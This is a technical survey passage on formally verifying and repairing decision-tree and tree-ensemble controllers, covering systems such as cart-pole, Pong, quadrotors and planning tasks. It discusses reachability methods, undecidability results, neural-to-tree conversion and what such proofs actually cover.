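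A comparison with the filter switched on would be more informative, and it looks feasible. For neural controllers, Vinzent and Hoffmann made predicate abstraction run nearly as fast with the filter as without it. The ADD method could apply the filter by lowering an action's total wherever none of that action's guards holds, then finding the highest total. Box splitting would need a larger change, because a guard that links several variables does not describe a box.

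## Tree controllers of continuous physical systems

All 30 controllers in that comparison act on whole-number variables. In physical systems, such as a drone or a pole balanced on a moving cart, positions and speeds can take any real value in a range, so the states cannot be listed or stored exactly in BDDs.

A single tree's action regions still consist of boxes, one for each leaf, but the system's motion makes verification difficult. Between two decisions, the state follows a differential equation, which can stretch, rotate or bend a box of states into a shape that is no longer a box. A verifier then has to work with the exact shape, which is often impossible, or enclose it in a simpler shape that contains extra states.

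### VIPER and the first proofs

Early proofs avoided this difficulty by using linear formulas for the motion. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. In each round after the first, VIPER runs the latest tree, records the action the network would have picked in each state the tree reaches, and trains a new tree on all the records so far. Training gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward, which keeps the trees small. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while a similar method without the weighting needed 7,967.

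The most complete proof concerned a toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle at the bottom of the screen. The state consists of five real numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The ball moves up or down by at least one unit per step on a screen 20 units high, so a ball that starts in the upper half must return there within 40 steps unless the paddle misses it. Proving that the paddle doesn't miss during one such round trip is enough for a game of any length, because each trip ends in the upper half, where the next can begin.

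In each step, the ball moves in a straight line or bounces, and the leaf reached in the tree determines how the paddle moves. The next state is therefore a piecewise linear function of the current one. Bastani and colleagues wrote out this function for every step of a trip and used the solver Z3 to search for a run in which the ball did not return.

Z3 found a case in which the 31-node tree could lose, although it had played perfectly in tests. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The neural teacher did not fail in this situation. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix the problem by adding a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action there, or by lengthening the paddle by one unit. Z3 proved that the controller never loses with either repair. Each check took less than five seconds.

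Bastani and colleagues had no model of how the original Atari game moves, so they could check only single decisions of the 769-node tree. For five random states, they computed how far all the variables can change before the tree picks a different action. This is the distance to the nearest leaf with another action, and they found it in under 2.9 seconds per state by solving a small optimisation problem for each such leaf. Since every leaf is a box, comparing intervals would give the same distance. The verifier Reluplex, applied to a neural network, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

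The remaining proofs were about cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Its state consists of the cart's position p and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω. A tree with a single test kept the pole up for all 200 steps in experiments. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps of a linear approximation of the system. Bastani and colleagues did not bound the error of this approximation, so the proof strictly applies only to the approximate system.

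Ten steps are also too few to reveal most failures. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) trained 21 cart-pole trees with VIPER and, for 20 of them, found actual runs that failed before step 200. One of these trees had a near-perfect average reward and was provably safe for the first ten steps. It failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled start states.

Bastani and colleagues also proved that one cart-pole controller brings the pole back to rest if it starts close enough. They looked for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at rest, positive everywhere else and decreasing as the system moves. The tree again had a single test, but each leaf contained a linear formula for the force on the cart. The proof used only the leaf that contains the resting point and a polynomial approximation of the equations. It took 3.9 seconds and covered all states in which every variable is between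 −0.03 and 0.03.

The general argument behind this proof has a gap. Bastani and colleagues consider the states that lie in the leaf's box and have a Lyapunov value below some limit. A run could leave the box, and so switch to another leaf's formula, while its Lyapunov value stays below the limit. To rule this out, the limit must be low enough that every state below it lies in the box.

### Following a set of states through the tree

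Writing out each step as a formula does not work when the state changes continuously between decisions. Schilling and colleagues developed the first algorithm for verifying decision trees in this setting. They assume that the controller reads the state at regular intervals, called control periods, and keeps its action fixed until the next reading. The algorithm follows all possible states together:

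1. Place the set of start states at the root of the tree.
2. At each test, check whether the whole set lies on one side of the threshold. If it does, send it to the matching child. If it straddles the threshold, cut it in two and send each part to its own child.
3. When a piece reaches a leaf, compute where the leaf's action takes it during one control period.
4. Return each resulting set to the root and repeat until the time limit.

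The cart-pole tree has two tests. It pushes the cart left if the pole is leaning left (θ ≤ −0.014) or swinging left (ω ≤ −0.201), and right otherwise. Angles are in radians, and a control period lasts 0.02 time units.

In an example from Schilling and colleagues, p and v start at 0, while θ and ω can each be anything from −0.05 to 0.05. The threshold θ = −0.014 cuts this set in two. The threshold for ω has no effect yet, because ω is above −0.201 in every start state. Pushing the cart one way swings the pole the other way, so one control period has approximately this effect:

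| θ before | ω before | Push | θ after | ω after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.050 to −0.014 | −0.05 to 0.05 | left | −0.049 to −0.011 | 0.10 to 0.21 |
| −0.014 to 0.050 | −0.05 to 0.05 | right | −0.017 to 0.049 | −0.21 to −0.10 |

The set that moved left straddles θ = −0.014 again, so the program cuts it into two pieces. The set that moved right now straddles both thresholds and splits into three. After only two decisions, one set has become five. (These numbers use the equations printed in the paper. In the usual version of cart-pole, a push changes ω by nearly twice as much, so the pieces would be different.)

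Schilling and colleagues verify a stricter property than the reach-avoid property used so far. Every run must avoid unsafe states and reach the goal within the time limit.

### Violations between two readings

A run can be safe at every reading and unsafe in between, so checking only the readings can miss a violation. Suppose a drone must stay below a height of 1. At one reading, it is at 0.995 and rising at a speed of 0.2, and the controller picks an acceleration of −2. After t time units, its height is 0.995 + 0.2t − t². At t = 0.1 the height is 1.005, which breaks the limit, but by the next reading, at t = 0.2, it is back to 0.995.

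Schilling and colleagues therefore compute every state the system passes through. They describe a set of states by a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. For example, x² − x + 1 ± 0.5, with x between −1 and 1, describes the numbers from 0.25 to 3.5. For a moving set, the polynomial also depends on time. Evaluating the Taylor model at the end of the control period gives a set containing all possible states at the next reading. Evaluating it over the whole period gives a set containing all the states on the way, which the program compares with the unsafe states.

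### How cutting adds error and work

A set with slanted or curved sides is hard to cut exactly, so the program first encloses it in a box. As in the Turtlebot model, the extra states in the box can cause false alarms but can't invalidate a proof of safety.

The extra states build up over time. Suppose the motion rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees in each control period. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is about 1.4 times as wide. After eight periods, the real square is back where it started, but a program that computes a new box each period ends up with one 16 times as wide.

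To limit the error, Schilling and colleagues use a box only when they have to cut a set. They don't cut it if all the leaves it reaches have the same action. A user can also divide the start states into smaller sets, which are less likely to straddle a threshold.

Each cut also creates more sets to follow. A tree with ℓ leaves can cut a set into up to ℓ pieces in every control period, so there can be up to ℓᵏ pieces after k periods. For the cart-pole tree, with three leaves and 25 periods, this bound is about 850 billion. The actual number must have been far lower, because the verification took less than a minute. Schilling and colleagues found that the number of times a set straddles a threshold affects the difficulty more than the size of the tree.

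The analysis can stop early if all the sets at the start of a control period lie inside sets that the program has already explored. No new states can appear after that, so the result holds for unlimited time. This happened for θ and ω in cart-pole, so the pole never leans further than 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees. The proof is valid without tracking the cart's position, because neither the tree's decisions nor the pole's motion depends on it. However, the result does not limit that position, so the cart could still roll off the end of a real track.

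### Results on four systems

Schilling and colleagues verified trees for a quadrotor that has to follow a path through a corridor, and for the standard cart-pole, acrobot and mountain-car problems. An acrobot is a two-link pendulum that has to swing its free end up to a certain height. In mountain-car, a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to reach the top of a hill. Mountain-car moves in discrete steps, so there is nothing to check between readings.

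| System | Variables | Nodes in tree | Depth | Time limit | Average time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 6 | 177 | 10 | 6 time units (30 periods) | 84 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 time units (25 periods) | 15 s |
| Acrobot, smaller tree | 4 | 7 | 2 | 100 time units | 101 s |
| Acrobot, larger tree | 4 | 9 | 3 | 100 time units | 113 s |
| Mountain-car | 2 | 9 | 3 | 200 steps | 7 s |

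All the controllers passed, and the car reached the hilltop within 132 steps. The paper's text gives longer times for three of the systems, though they are still short for a laptop: 6.5 minutes for the quadrotor, 40 seconds for cart-pole and 16 seconds for mountain-car.

The quadrotor tree imitates a neural network that other researchers had already verified. They had to split the start states into 16 parts, which took 10 to 59 minutes each. Schilling and colleagues verified the tree for all the start states at once. A general-purpose tool for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions did much worse on cart-pole. It analysed the first four control periods in 22 seconds, then got stuck in the fifth, when it first had to cut a set.

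Some of the start sets were very small. The acrobot's first angle, for example, was either fixed at a single value or limited to a range 0.001 radians wide. The mountain-car proof covered starting positions from −0.505 to −0.445, less than a third of the usual range of −0.6 to −0.4. Schilling and colleagues also tried a harder version of cart-pole, in which the pole starts out hanging down, but could not verify it.

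### Why no method can always succeed

The reach-avoid problem is already undecidable for nonlinear equations of motion, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case. Schilling and colleagues prove that it remains undecidable for tree controllers even under the simplest possible motion, in which the action alone sets each variable's velocity.

The proof uses a tree controller to simulate a two-counter machine, a simple computer with two counters and a list of numbered instructions. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter, jumps to another instruction if a counter is zero, or stops the machine. No program can determine for every such machine whether it will eventually stop.

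The controlled system has one variable for each counter and one for the number of the current instruction. The tree tests the instruction number first, then a counter if the instruction requires it. The leaf's action changes the variables as the machine would. Suppose instruction 3 is "if the first counter is zero, jump to instruction 7". The action then adds 4 to the instruction number if the counter is zero and 1 otherwise. The stop instruction sets the number to 0, which is the goal. A method that could always decide whether the controller reaches the goal could therefore decide whether the machine stops.

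The argument also works for safety if 0 is the unsafe value instead of the goal. It requires counters without an upper limit, so it does not apply to the planning tasks, where every variable has a finite range.

With a time limit, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete. The proof that polynomial memory is enough uses a program that guesses a start state and follows a single run, storing only the current state and a step counter. A limit of a billion steps needs only a 30-bit counter, so the memory stays small even when the run is very long.

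To show that the problem is as hard as any in this class, Schilling and colleagues simulate a Turing machine whose tape holds just its input and two end markers. Each tape cell has its own variable, and two more variables store the machine's internal state and its position on the tape. The tree branches on the internal state, the position and the symbol at that position, and the leaf it reaches carries out the machine's next move. In the paper's example, three internal states, three positions and four symbols give a tree with 36 leaves. The machine has at most 3 × 3 × 4³ = 576 configurations, so 576 steps are enough to determine whether it accepts its input. The number of configurations grows exponentially with the length of the tape, while the tree grows only polynomially.

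Each decision in these constructions is easy to analyse because the controller is a single tree. The difficulty comes from repeating the decisions. But for an ensemble, even deciding whether the controller ever picks a given action is NP-hard.

### Converting a neural network into an equivalent tree

In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) convert a neural network into a tree that picks the same action in every state. One can then verify the tree and run the network, whereas a proof about a tree that only imitates the network would not apply to the network.

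The conversion works for networks whose neurons output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Across states that activate the same neurons, each action's score is a linear function of the state. The tree therefore tests whether each neuron is active, layer by layer, and then compares the scores. The program adds a branch only if some state can reach it.

In the paper's smallest example, the only hidden neuron computes max(0, x), and the three actions have scores of 0.001, 0 and max(0, x). The tree first tests whether x ≤ 0 and, if not, whether x ≤ 0.001. It has three leaves, two for action 1 and one for action 3. The single test x ≤ 0.001 would give the same actions, so the conversion does not always produce the smallest tree.

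These tests compare weighted sums of the variables with a threshold, so methods based on boxes can't split the regions exactly. The trees can also become large. Chang and colleagues prove that, for fixed numbers of inputs, layers and actions, the number of nodes grows at most polynomially with the width of the layers. But for cart-pole, which has four inputs, the bound for a network with two hidden layers grows with the eighth power of the width. The networks in their experiments were small, and each conversion took less than a minute.

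Chang and colleagues compared verification times for the networks and the equivalent trees. They first used bounded model checking, with a single query for the whole run. On mountain-car, where the network had just one hidden neuron, the solver took more than 60,000 seconds for runs longer than 38 steps with the network and 64 steps with the tree. On cart-pole, it could not get past ten steps with either controller.

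Verification worked much better when the run was divided into short stretches and the reachable states were enclosed in a box after each one, although this adds error. With this method, mountain-car runs covered 200 steps, and the trees were up to 21 times as fast to verify as the networks. For cart-pole over 25 steps, the trees were at most twice as fast. The trees' advantage increased with the number of layers in the network.

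### Longer proofs and automatic repair

In *VESPA*, König and colleagues return to trees that test one variable at a time, and compare two ways of representing sets of states: boxes and zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes with flat sides, such as parallelograms. Boxes can be cut exactly at a threshold, but the system's motion adds error. Linear motion turns a zonotope into another zonotope without error, but cutting one usually requires a new approximation. They used boxes for cart-pole, where the controllers change action often, and zonotopes for mountain-car, where position and velocity are closely linked. They considered only discrete steps.

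When verification failed, König and colleagues traced the failing sets back to earlier states and trained the controller further from those states. On cart-pole, this increased the average number of provably safe steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Additional training from ordinary start states increased it to at least 85.2. The verifier could not prove any controller safe for all 200 steps, and 40 of the 48 runs ended because it ran out of memory. The average reward also fell, from 496 to 423 out of 500.

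Results were better on mountain-car. From the full range of start positions, 53 of 60 runs produced a controller that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps, compared with 46 of 60 for training from ordinary start states. In a separate check of the original controllers, 98.6% of the small start sets without a proof contained a real failure, so approximation error had little effect here. It mattered more on cart-pole, where dividing the start states that led to the first apparent violation into 16 parts extended the proof in 16 of 21 cases.

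*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) also covers the motion between readings. Its controllers are digital circuits rather than trees, but they too use a single action throughout each box of a finite grid. If the verifier can't prove safety, the repair program searches for boxes where a different action would avoid the problem. It may have to go back several steps, because a car that is already too close and too fast will crash even if it brakes. The repair leaves the actions in all other boxes unchanged.

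In an adaptive cruise control task, Kresse and colleagues repaired five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. This took about 19 seconds per controller when the program was given only the collision states. In a task with a moving car, 1,000 sampled runs of the original controller were all safe, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. Changing the action in 39 boxes was enough to prove the controller safe. It is unclear whether the sampled runs missed a real danger or the approximation caused a false alarm.

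A different approach is to build a shield, a component that allows only certain actions in each state. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes how to turn a shield defined on a grid into a decision tree that allows exactly the same actions in each state. The algorithm repeatedly merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions, as long as the result is still a box, so the tree may need far fewer boxes than the grid.

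Little work has been done on tree ensembles that control continuous motion. Jain and colleagues' Turtlebot study used ensembles with real-valued inputs but discrete steps, and König and colleagues leave ensembles to future work. Schilling and colleagues' algorithm could in principle handle them, because it accepts any procedure that divides a set of states into pieces with one action each. Schubert and Höller's box splitting is such a procedure if it starts from a box around the current states instead of the whole state space. Its early tests for a base case might be even more useful here than in the planning tasks, because every cut they prevent would also avoid an approximation error.

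## What a proof about a tree controller covers

A successful proof by any of these methods shows that, in the given model and from the given start states, the system controlled by this tree or ensemble never enters an unsafe state before it reaches a goal. Relying on the proof for a real machine also assumes that the machine runs that exact tree or ensemble, that the model allows everything that can really happen, and that avoiding the unsafe states is enough to make the controller worth using.

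### The network that the tree imitates

Many tree controllers imitate a neural network, but a proof about the tree does not apply to the network. Either can fail where the other does not, as happened in toy Pong and on Turtlebot.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, argue that safety properties verified for the trees nevertheless hold for the neural networks in practice. They trained neural controllers for teams of drones that search for three fixed targets on a 20 × 20 grid. In each step, a drone stays in place or moves to a neighbouring cell, and sends one of 128 messages to the drones within range. For each drone, they trained a decision tree on 100,000 recorded decisions. Trees trained on raw observations matched the network in only 78.2% of cases. With 50 hand-designed inputs, such as the distance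 to the nearest target, agreement for teams of five rose to 97.9% on 20,000 held-out decisions.

They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that computes the probability of events, and checked 18 requirements. The model met 16 of them, including all five safety requirements. Finally, they tested the original networks in 10,000 simulated runs of up to 200 steps and compared the results.

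| Event | Computed for the trees | Sampled for the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone violates the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| All drones keep their distance throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team captures all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The safety figures are close, but fidelity does not explain why. If the tree and the network disagree in 2.1% of decisions, independently each time, a single drone has a 0.979⁵⁰ ≈ 35% chance of going 50 steps without a disagreement, and a 1.4% chance of going 200. For a team of five, the chance of no disagreement in 50 steps is about 0.5%.

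Real disagreements are not independent. Farooq and Iqbal found that 68% of them occurred when a drone had at least three others in range. Because disagreements cluster, more runs have none than the calculation suggests, and the other runs have more. 7% occurred within two cells of another drone, which is reassuring only if drones are that close in more than 7% of all decisions.

A disagreement between the network and the tree may be harmless, but it may also take the network into a state that the tree never enters, which a proof about the tree does not cover. Farooq and Iqbal show that the network's failure probability is at most p + H × ε, where p is the tree's failure probability, H the number of steps and ε the share of decisions on which the two disagree. With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the bound is 4.2, which is vacuous, as they acknowledge, because no probability exceeds 1. For the bound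 to meet their 1% limit on collisions, ε would have to be at most 0.0035%, or one disagreement in about 28,600 decisions. A test on 20,000 decisions could not establish this even if it found no disagreements.

The evidence about the networks therefore comes from the simulated runs, which would provide the same evidence without the trees. Those runs also show that the networks are not safe by the strict standard used for the planning tasks, under which a single possible collision counts as failure.

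The figures for the trees are also estimates. The PRISM model follows two drones at a time and represents the others by random behaviour estimated from 1,000 runs. It also replaces each leaf's action with a random one with a probability of 6% on average. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that the results err on the safe side. Their worst-case estimate for seven drones contains an arithmetic error. They allow an error of 0.08 percentage points for each of the 21 pairs, or 1.68 points in total, and say this leaves the collision probability well below 1%. Adding 1.68 points to the computed 0.41% gives 2.09%.

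The simplest remedy is to run the verified tree instead of the network. Anyone who must run the network needs a proof about either the network itself or an exactly equivalent tree, like those Chang and colleagues build.

### Trees that inherit a guarantee

A tree needs no proof of its own if it only picks actions already known to be safe. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that builds such trees from a controller that another program has computed from a model of the environment. This controller is a table listing the permitted actions for each state. The tree picks only from those actions, so it is safe if they all are.

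dtControl splits the table by tests on the variables until all the states in a leaf have at least one permitted action in common, then puts that action in the leaf. Ordinary tree learning accepts some errors on its training data in the hope of doing better on new data. dtControl accepts none, because it does not have to generalise: the table already contains every state that matters.

One of its examples is a car that must not hit the car in front but should stay close to it. The controller's table has 300,000 lines and takes up 418 megabytes. A tree that represents the table exactly has 987 nodes. Keeping one shared action per leaf reduces this to three nodes, but the resulting controller slows down to the minimum speed, so it avoids a crash but does not keep up. When Ashok and colleagues derived tests from the equations of motion, they got a tree of 11 nodes that retains every permitted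 action.

The choice among permitted actions matters more for reaching a goal than for staying safe. If a state permits both waiting and moving on, a tree that always waits there is safe but never reaches the goal. Ashok and colleagues suggest avoiding this by computing a table in which every permitted action makes progress.

The main limit is the size of the table. The largest table in their experiments has 16.6 million states, whereas the Transport task has about 1.8 × 10¹⁴. When the table would be too large, one has to train a controller and verify it afterwards.

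In *dtControl 2+ε*, Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) give up exactness to get much smaller trees. Their program works on models with known probabilities. The user sets a tolerance ε, and the program looks for a small tree whose result from the initial state is within ε of the best possible. It ignores states where the choice makes no difference or that the controller never reaches. It then computes how well the finished tree performs in the model, and simplifies less if the loss exceeds ε.

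In a task with a robot that may slide downhill into obstacles, the earlier version needed 33 nodes. The new one needs 21 without loss and five with ε = 0.001. With ε = 0.01, it produced trees of at most 15 nodes for 30 of 38 benchmarks, and 18 of those had a single node. A controller with a one-node tree can still take different actions, because it picks a random available action whenever the tree's action is unavailable.

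Unlike a fidelity score, this guarantee applies to the controller's performance over whole runs. But it is weaker than strict safety, because a tolerance of 0.01 allows the tree to fail with a probability of 1% even if the best controller never fails.

### Errors in the model

A proof applies to the real system only if the model includes every transition the system can make. Extra transitions can only cause false alarms, but a missing one can make the proof wrong about the real system. In the running example, the same tree went from safe to unsafe when action a could raise x by 2 as well as by 1. If a real car sometimes skids two cells and the model allows only one, the car could crash even though the proof is correct for the model.

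The 11-node tree for the cruise-control task was so easy to read that Ashok and colleagues found a bug in the original model. A verifier cannot find such a bug because its proof assumes the model is correct.

Simplifying time can also narrow what a proof covers. Schilling and colleagues note that replacing continuous motion with discrete steps weakens the guarantee. A limit on the number of steps leaves everything later uncovered. König and colleagues aimed to verify cart-pole for 200 steps but measured its reward over 500. They suggest this mismatch likely caused the drop in average reward, since their additional training also stopped at step 200.

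What a proof covers depends just as much on the definition of "unsafe". In the Beluga task of Jain and colleagues, a state is unsafe if every rack is full. In their version of the task, Cascioli and colleagues call a state unsafe if the controller has moved parts on and off the racks too often. A proof that a controller avoids one of these hazards doesn't show that it avoids the other.

### Safe because nothing happens

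A controller that chooses an impossible action and gets stuck counts as safe, but what a real machine would do next depends on its software. The controllers that Schubert and Höller verify stop, those of Cascioli and colleagues choose only among possible actions, and those of Kinská and colleagues fall back on a random one. If a truck's controller responds to an impossible action by trying its second choice, a proof that treats the run as finished does not cover what the truck does next.

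Symbolic search could detect this with little extra work. In each round, after removing the goal states, the program would intersect the frontier with each action's region and keep the states where none of that action's guards holds. The controller gets stuck in any such state. The safe version of the running example passes this check, because the only reachable state in which the controller picks an impossible action is the goal (9, 4).

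Ruling out impossible actions does not guarantee progress. One of Cascioli and colleagues' Transport controllers picked only possible actions. Repair reduced its share of unsafe start states from 2.3% to zero, but the controller reached the goal in none of its sampled runs, before or after repair.

Proving that a controller reaches its goal usually requires an assumption about the outcomes of its actions, since an action that may fail could fail for ever. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, state that the usual assumption is fairness, which means that if the controller takes an action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome occurs infinitely often. With finitely many states, a fair controller always reaches a goal if some goal remains reachable from every state it can enter. A program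 could test this by searching backwards from the goals through the reached set. A controller that drives a truck back and forth between two locations for ever would fail the test.

### Finding the faulty decisions

When a proof fails because the controller really is unsafe, the verifier returns an unsafe run. Most decisions on such a run may be harmless, so a repair must first identify those that are to blame. Cascioli and colleagues do this in a loop:

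1. Generate unsafe runs by fuzzing.
2. Find the faulty decisions on these runs.
3. Change the ensemble so that it picks a different action in every faulty state found so far.
4. Repeat until no new faults turn up, then run a verifier. If it finds another unsafe run, return to step 2.

A decision is a fault if some controller could still have guaranteed safety from that state, but one possible outcome of the chosen action leads to a state where no controller can. In the unsafe version of the running example, action a may jump straight from x = 4 to x = 6, which is unsafe, when y ≤ 3. Moving up to y = 4 first would have avoided this, so choosing a there is a fault. Moving right from x = 3 is not a fault, because the controller can still turn upwards at x = 4 or x = 5.

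Finding faults therefore means deciding whether a safe controller exists from a given state. A depth-first search called TarjanSafe does this quickly on the benchmarks, but Schmalz and Jain prove that it can take exponential time. In their counterexample, the search has to follow about a billion paths through a task with 62 states. Working backwards from the unsafe states takes linear time but is impractical, because there are usually too many of them. Schmalz and Jain's own algorithm, iPI, starts from an existing controller and changes it only where it finds a problem. It is about as fast as TarjanSafe on the old benchmarks, and its worst-case running time is polynomial in the number of states and actions.

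### Changing as few scores as possible

Cascioli and colleagues repair an ensemble by changing the scores in its leaves and leaving the tests unchanged. They find the new scores by solving an optimisation problem that minimises the sum of the absolute changes. For every fault, the new scores must give the faulty action a lower total than at least one other possible action.

A linear program cannot contain a maximum, so the condition involving "highest" requires a yes/no variable for each alternative action. If the variable is 1, that alternative must beat the faulty action, and if it is 0, a large constant makes the condition hold automatically. At least one of these variables must be 1. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which solvers such as Gurobi handle. It needs to include only the leaves that some faulty state reaches, at most one per tree for each fault.

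Sometimes no solution exists. Suppose two faulty states reach the same leaf in every tree, and only actions a and b are possible in each. If a is wrong in one state and b is wrong in the other, no set of scores can correct both. When there is no solution, the solver identifies a smallest set of conflicting conditions, and the program trains a new tree that sends the states involved to different leaves. Its scores all start at 0, so adding the tree changes no decision until the solver adjusts them. Cascioli and colleagues prove that a solution exists after finitely many such additions.

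The repair guarantees that the ensemble no longer picks the faulty action, but the replacement may also be faulty, and a later round then has to find it. If the task has finitely many states and a safe controller exists, the loop eventually ends with one, given unlimited time and memory. The retraining used by König and colleagues has no such guarantee, since a tree may fail again from the same states after more training.

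### How a repair changes the action regions

Each leaf belongs to many leaf combinations, so changing a leaf's score can change the action in states that were never faulty. The repair can change which action is chosen in each combination's box, but the boxes stay the same unless the repair adds a tree.

In the running example, the four faulty states all have x = 4 and y ≤ 3, and their totals are 3 for a and 2.5 for b. Raising b's score by slightly more than 0.5 in any one of the three leaves they reach fixes all four. The table shows the effect of adding 0.6.

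| Leaf with the higher score for b | States that switch from a to b |
|---|---|
| Tree 1, x < 5 | 12 (x from 2 to 4, y < 4) |
| Tree 2, y < 4 | the same 12 |
| Tree 3, x ≥ 2 | the same 12, and the 30 with x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 4 |

All three repairs make the controller safe, and the solver's objective scores them equally, so the solver could return any of them. Changing tree 1 or tree 2 produces a controller that turns upwards a little earlier and still reaches the goal. Changing tree 3 enlarges the region of b from 20 states to 62. The controller then keeps moving up after passing the danger until it reaches y = 9, where b is impossible. If an impossible action ends the run, the controller never reaches the goal. If the controller may pick only possible actions, it turns right at y = 9 and reaches the goal after a detour.

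The smallest change in an ensemble's scores may not be the smallest change in its behaviour. A verifier also has to recompute the action regions after every repair, because a proof about the old ensemble does not cover the new one.

### Results of the repair loop

Cascioli and colleagues started from boosted ensembles of 20 trees with a depth limit of 5. Their main results cover 21 tasks. The verifiers proved the repaired controllers safe on six of them. On 12 others, the share of unsafe start states fell, but verification ran out of time or memory. The loop could not finish the analysis or the repair on two tasks. On the remaining task, a truck on an icy one-way road, every controller is unsafe from every start state, so no repair could help. Across the full set of 47 tasks, the verifiers proved nine controllers safe.

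Cascioli and colleagues measured the side effects by comparing their method, on the same faults, with a simpler one that adds a "penalty tree" for each fault. This tree lowers the score of the faulty action in the state where the fault occurs and changes nothing else.

| Task | Faults | Unsafe starts: before / new scores / penalty trees | Runs that reach the goal: before / new scores / penalty trees |
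|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga 4 | 203 | 100% / 0% / 79.1% | 85.0% / 100% / 94.3% |
| Beluga 5 | 2,574 | 100% / 0% / 100% | 69.4% / 100% / 88.3% |
| One-way line, large version | 11,349 | 100% / 1.2% / 95.3% | 0% / 98.8% / 4.7% |
| 8 blocks, cost-ignoring | 1 | 1.1% / 0% / 0% | 92.0% / 77.7% / 92.8% |
| 8 blocks, cost-aware | 15 | 1.3% / 0% / 0.9% | 91.8% / 37.3% / 92.7% |

In Beluga, the repair succeeded mostly through its side effects, because the new scores also corrected similar states that the loop had not visited. Correcting only the 2,574 faulty states left the controller unsafe from every start state. The verifiers proved both repaired Beluga controllers safe. The larger one needed 19 additional trees and 45 hours of solver time.

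In Blocksworld, the same effect did harm. The new scores sent the cost-aware controller into cycles, while penalty trees for the same 15 faults did not reduce its goal-reaching. Correcting the cost-ignoring controller's single fault by changing scores reduced goal-reaching by 14 percentage points, while one penalty tree removed the unsafe starts without any reduction. When there are only a few faults, it therefore makes sense to try penalty trees first and verify the result. Cascioli and colleagues used penalty trees only for comparison and did not run the loop with them, so further rounds might also have removed the 0.9% of unsafe starts in the cost-aware case.
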